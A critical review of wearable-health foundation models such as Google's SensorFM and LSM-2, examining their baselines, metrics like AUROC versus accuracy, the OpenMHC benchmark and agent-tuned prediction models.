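SensorFM is Google's much larger successor to LSM-2. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports pre-training it on recordings from five million people and testing it on 35 prediction tasks, using data from 13,985 people in three health studies.

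According to the paper's abstract, the pre-training data cover more than one trillion minutes. The researchers took at most ten weeks of data from each of five million people, which comes to no more than 504 billion minutes. The total must include the same minutes more than once, perhaps once for each sensor. The dataset is still enormous, but the trillion-minute figure isn't comparable to a count of hours worn.

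SensorFM beat a model based on engineered features on 34 of the 35 tasks, losing only on pre-diabetes. The two systems compare as follows:

| | Engineered features | SensorFM |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the final model | 680 features, condensed to 50 numbers | The embedding, condensed to 50 numbers |
| Final model | Logistic or linear regression | The same |
| Tuning of the final model | Fixed settings, no search described | The same |
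| Gaps | Missing share recorded as a feature, then gaps filled with straight lines | Gaps marked and ignored |

This protocol is equal in the narrow sense and is a reasonable way to compare two sets of inputs, but it doesn't test the best that engineered features can do. Condensing 680 features to 50 numbers keeps whatever varies most between people, which may not be what predicts disease. A method that can select and combine individual features might do much better. As in the earlier comparisons with identical settings, the better model can win by a margin that is too large or too small.

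The lead also shrinks when both systems get basic facts about each person. The paper's per-task scores allow a simple calculation of the average lead in AUROC:

| Tasks | Sensor data only | Both also get age, sex, body-mass index and race |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 yes-or-no tasks | 0.051 | 0.035 |
| The 8 on heart, lung and metabolic health | 0.027 | 0.009 |

With these facts included, SensorFM wins 26 of the 31 tasks where the comparison is possible. The right-hand column is the more practical one, because a doctor or insurer would nearly always know a patient's age and sex. Some of the medical tasks are also very small. Only about 35 people in the cardiovascular test had a cardiovascular diagnosis.

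### A baseline that may have broken

Some of the baseline's scores look wrong. The researchers divided people into five groups and tested each group with a model trained on the other four. SensorFM's estimates of age had an average correlation of 0.920 with true age, and this hardly varied between groups. The baseline averaged 0.662 but varied widely, with a range of 0.383 to 0.830 for one standard deviation either side. With nearly 2,800 people in each group, chance should move the correlation by only about 0.01.

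A baseline that scored about 0.76 in four groups and close to zero in the fifth would produce almost exactly these figures. The scores for body-mass index, height, anxiety, stress and sleep problems have similarly wide spreads. One possible cause is a feature such as the coefficient of variation, which divides by an average and can become very large when the average is near zero.

If that happened, SensorFM would still perform best on all these tasks, but its lead on age would fall from 0.26 to 0.16. Google could settle this by publishing the results for each of the five groups, which would reveal nothing about individuals.

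### Thirty thousand attempts by agents

Narayanswamy and colleagues then had AI agents write and test better final models. Five agents, each running on a different version of Google's Gemini, made up to 20 attempts per task, with and without sharing ideas. In total they ran 30,516 experiments.

For each task and group, Google's researchers set aside a fifth of the training data and used it to compare the agents' solutions. They then tested the best solution once, on people whose data had played no part in the choice, so the published results aren't just the luckiest of 30,000 scores. Each choice was also made from only about 174 attempts.

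The agents' solutions matched or beat the simple final model on 29 of the 35 tasks. However, the agents worked with SensorFM's full embeddings, while the simple model got a condensed version. The agents didn't receive the engineered features, so their scores can't be compared with the original baseline. The win on 34 tasks is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the agents.

The agents raised the correlation for a ten-year heart disease risk score from 0.784 to 0.901. This is one of the largest gains, but it may have little to do with the watch. The score is calculated partly from facts such as age, which the agents also had, so they may have found a better way to reconstruct the formula. A search using only those facts would show how much of the gain came from reconstructing the formula.

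### Filling in a missing hour

SensorFM can also fill gaps in a wearer's daily totals. The researchers deleted one hour from each day and report that SensorFM "retains 99.7% accuracy in daily step count". The baseline adds up the remaining 23 hours without correcting for the missing one.

A much better baseline takes one line of arithmetic. If an hour is missing, multiply the total by 24/23.

| Average steps per day | Steps | Difference from the truth |
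|---|---|---|
| True value | 6,227 | – |
| No correction (Google's baseline) | 5,959 | −269 |
| SensorFM | 6,208 | −19 |
| No correction, multiplied by 24/23 | 6,218 | −10 |

The simple correction also comes closer than SensorFM for minutes of light exercise and for all three sleep stages. It would give a poor estimate for someone who went running during the missing hour, and SensorFM may well be better at detecting that. But the published figures are averages over everyone, and multiplication is enough to estimate those averages. A proper test would compare the two methods' errors on individual days.

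### Predictions as extra information

Google's last experiment used SensorFM to inform an AI health assistant. Gemini wrote health summaries for 31 people, and four physicians rated the summaries without knowing how Gemini had produced them. Summaries that drew on SensorFM's predictions scored higher than those based only on personal facts and daily averages. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of summaries that used people's real test results (p = 0.396).

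The experiment doesn't establish that the predictions are as good as real results. The two assistants had different information, because the real results covered only metabolic health while the predictions also covered mental health and sleep. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove equality, especially with 31 people. The fairest control would have been an assistant with predictions from the engineered features. Without one, the experiment shows that extra predictions improved the summaries, but not that they had to come from SensorFM.

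### JETS and "87% accuracy"

In 2025, the company Empirical Health introduced JETS, another foundation model for wearable data. In its press release, the company describes an AUROC of about 87% as "accuracy", which is a different measure.

Suppose two out of ten people have high blood pressure. A model puts their risk at 40% and 25%. It gives one of the eight healthy people 35%, another 30% and the other six less than 20%. There are 16 ways to pair an ill person with a healthy one. The model ranks the ill person higher in 14 of them, so its AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%.

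Its accuracy depends on where someone sets the alarm:

| Alarm threshold | People flagged | Ill people found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 0 of 2 | 80% |
| 38% | 1 ill | 1 of 2 | 90% |
| 20% | 2 ill, 2 healthy | 2 of 2 | 80% |
| 0% | Everyone | 2 of 2 | 20% |

The AUROC is 87.5% in every row. A program that calls everyone healthy would also be 80% accurate here, but its AUROC would be 50%. For a rarer disease, its accuracy would be higher. In the SensorFM study, 2.3% of people had a cardiovascular diagnosis, so predicting that nobody has one would be 97.7% accurate.

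AUROC is usually the better measure for comparing such models, and Empirical Health's number may be correct. But a customer who reads "87% accuracy" will probably conclude that the model is right for 87 of 100 people, or that a warning is 87% likely to be true, and the AUROC supports neither conclusion.

F1 can mislead too, because it depends on how common a condition is. The SensorFM agents raised the F1 for persistent stress from 0.718 to 0.786, one of their bigger improvements. Since 64.6% of the participants counted as stressed, a program that labels everyone as stressed would score 0.785. For employment, a program that labels everyone as employed would score 0.894, slightly above the agents' 0.888.

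### OpenMHC puts the models on open data

Until recently, outsiders had no large public dataset to test such models on. OpenMHC, released in July 2026, contains over 67 million hours of iPhone and Apple Watch recordings from 11,894 people in a Stanford heart study. Qualified researchers can download it for free after accepting a data use agreement. The code and trained weights are also public.

Schuetz and colleagues rebuilt LSM-2 and Apple's Wearable Health Behavior Model (WBM) from their published descriptions and compared both with older methods on 32 prediction tasks. The most important older method was XGBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It could select from 495 engineered features.

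Each score below is the average percentage reduction in error compared with a simple linear model. A negative score means the model had more error than the linear model.

| Method | All tasks | Age and sex | Medical conditions and risk | Vital signs and blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSM-2, rebuilt | +16.5 | +41.1 | −1.3 | +27.0 |
| XGBoost | +12.3 | +47.1 | −1.8 | +16.8 |
| MultiRocket (automatic features) | +8.1 | +27.7 | −4.8 | +9.2 |
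| WBM, rebuilt | +5.3 | +23.8 | −2.6 | +8.8 |
| Chronos-2 (general time-series model) | −3.3 | +10.8 | −9.4 | −15.6 |

LSM-2 ranked first, but XGBoost achieved three quarters of its improvement without pre-training. The 95% intervals for their improvements overlap slightly, from 14.1 to 18.8 for LSM-2 and from 9.8 to 14.6 for XGBoost. These results support LSM-2's design and also show how much a stronger baseline can reduce a model's lead.

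On medical conditions, no method beat the linear model, but only the linear model received age, sex and body-mass index, so the comparison is unequal in its favour. The result still fits the SensorFM results, where the lead on medical tasks nearly disappeared once both sides had the same personal information. For these conditions, a watch may add little to what a doctor can learn by asking someone's age and weight.

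Missing data affected the WBM score most. WBM needs at least one week in which the person wore the device enough. In 62.7% of cases there was no such week, and the researchers used the linear model's prediction instead, so most of the predictions behind the WBM score came from the linear model. Schuetz and colleagues disclose this and also compare the models on only the cases where WBM could make its own predictions, and LSM-2 was still clearly ahead.

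Part of that gap comes from the input, because LSM-2 uses minute-level data and WBM uses hourly data. When the researchers gave LSM-2 hourly data and WBM's smaller pre-training group, its overall score fell from +16.6 to +4.5. Most of the drop came from the hourly data.

The study isn't completely independent of Google, because one of its authors, Xin Liu, also helped lead the work on LSM-2 and SensorFM. Liu's involvement may have made the rebuilt LSM-2 better than an outsider's version, though the researchers warn that the two rebuilt models may not match the originals.

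### Simple summaries against a general model

*Beyond the Clinic* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used medical records and Fitbit data from All of Us, a large American research programme, to predict who would later develop one of ten conditions, including diabetes, depression and heart failure. It compared two ways of representing the Fitbit data. One used 221 summaries, such as the average, lowest, highest and trend of resting heart rate over 180 days. The other used 1,024 numbers from MOMENT, a foundation model for time series of all kinds. Both went into the same type of logistic regression.

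Across the ten conditions, the summaries generally did better than MOMENT. This is a useful warning about general-purpose models, but MOMENT was not specialised for wearables and received only one value per day for each measurement. Unlike SensorFM, it couldn't learn from changes in heart rate within a day. Two of the researchers, Daniel McDuff and Xuhai Xu, also worked on LSM-2 and SensorFM, so the result doesn't come from critics of such models.

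The study's headline claim is that adding wearable data to medical records improved AUROC by an average of 8.9%. For each condition, this compares the best of six combined models with the best of two models that use records alone. If the best models were chosen by their test scores, the combined group had more chances of a high score by luck, which could inflate the reported improvement.

The reported p-values below 0.001 are also too small. Wang and colleagues drew 100 random resamples from one test set and treated them as independent in a t-test, which makes the uncertainty look about ten times smaller than it is. Nearly every combined model beat its records-only counterpart, so wearable data probably help, but by an uncertain amount.

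### What a smaller dataset can't settle

OpenMHC does not prove that foundation models for wearables are hardly worth the effort. SensorFM's pre-training data come from about 420 times as many people as OpenMHC's. Half of OpenMHC's participants contributed no more than eight days, and the recordings come from Apple devices instead of the Fitbits and Pixel Watches used for SensorFM.

Google's own results suggest that scale matters. The engineered features had an average AUROC of about 0.695 on the 20 yes-or-no tasks. The table gives the best average for any size of SensorFM:

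| People in pre-training | Best SensorFM average |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.690 |
| 50,000 | 0.712 |
| 500,000 | 0.746 |
| 5 million | 0.752 |

With 5,000 people, pre-training did no better than the engineered features. OpenMHC is near the bottom of this table by number of people and between the second and third rows by hours of data. XGBoost's strong result on OpenMHC is compatible with a real advantage for SensorFM at five million people, but it raises the question of how large that advantage would be against XGBoost.

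Outsiders can't answer that. The SensorFM paper announces no release of data, code or weights, and the LSM-2 paper acknowledges that its private data prevent full replication. Even if the recordings stay private, Google could run the missing comparison itself by giving XGBoost the 680 features it already calculated and having its agents tune the result as they tuned SensorFM's. That would need no new pre-training, and the labelled data cover only 13,985 people.
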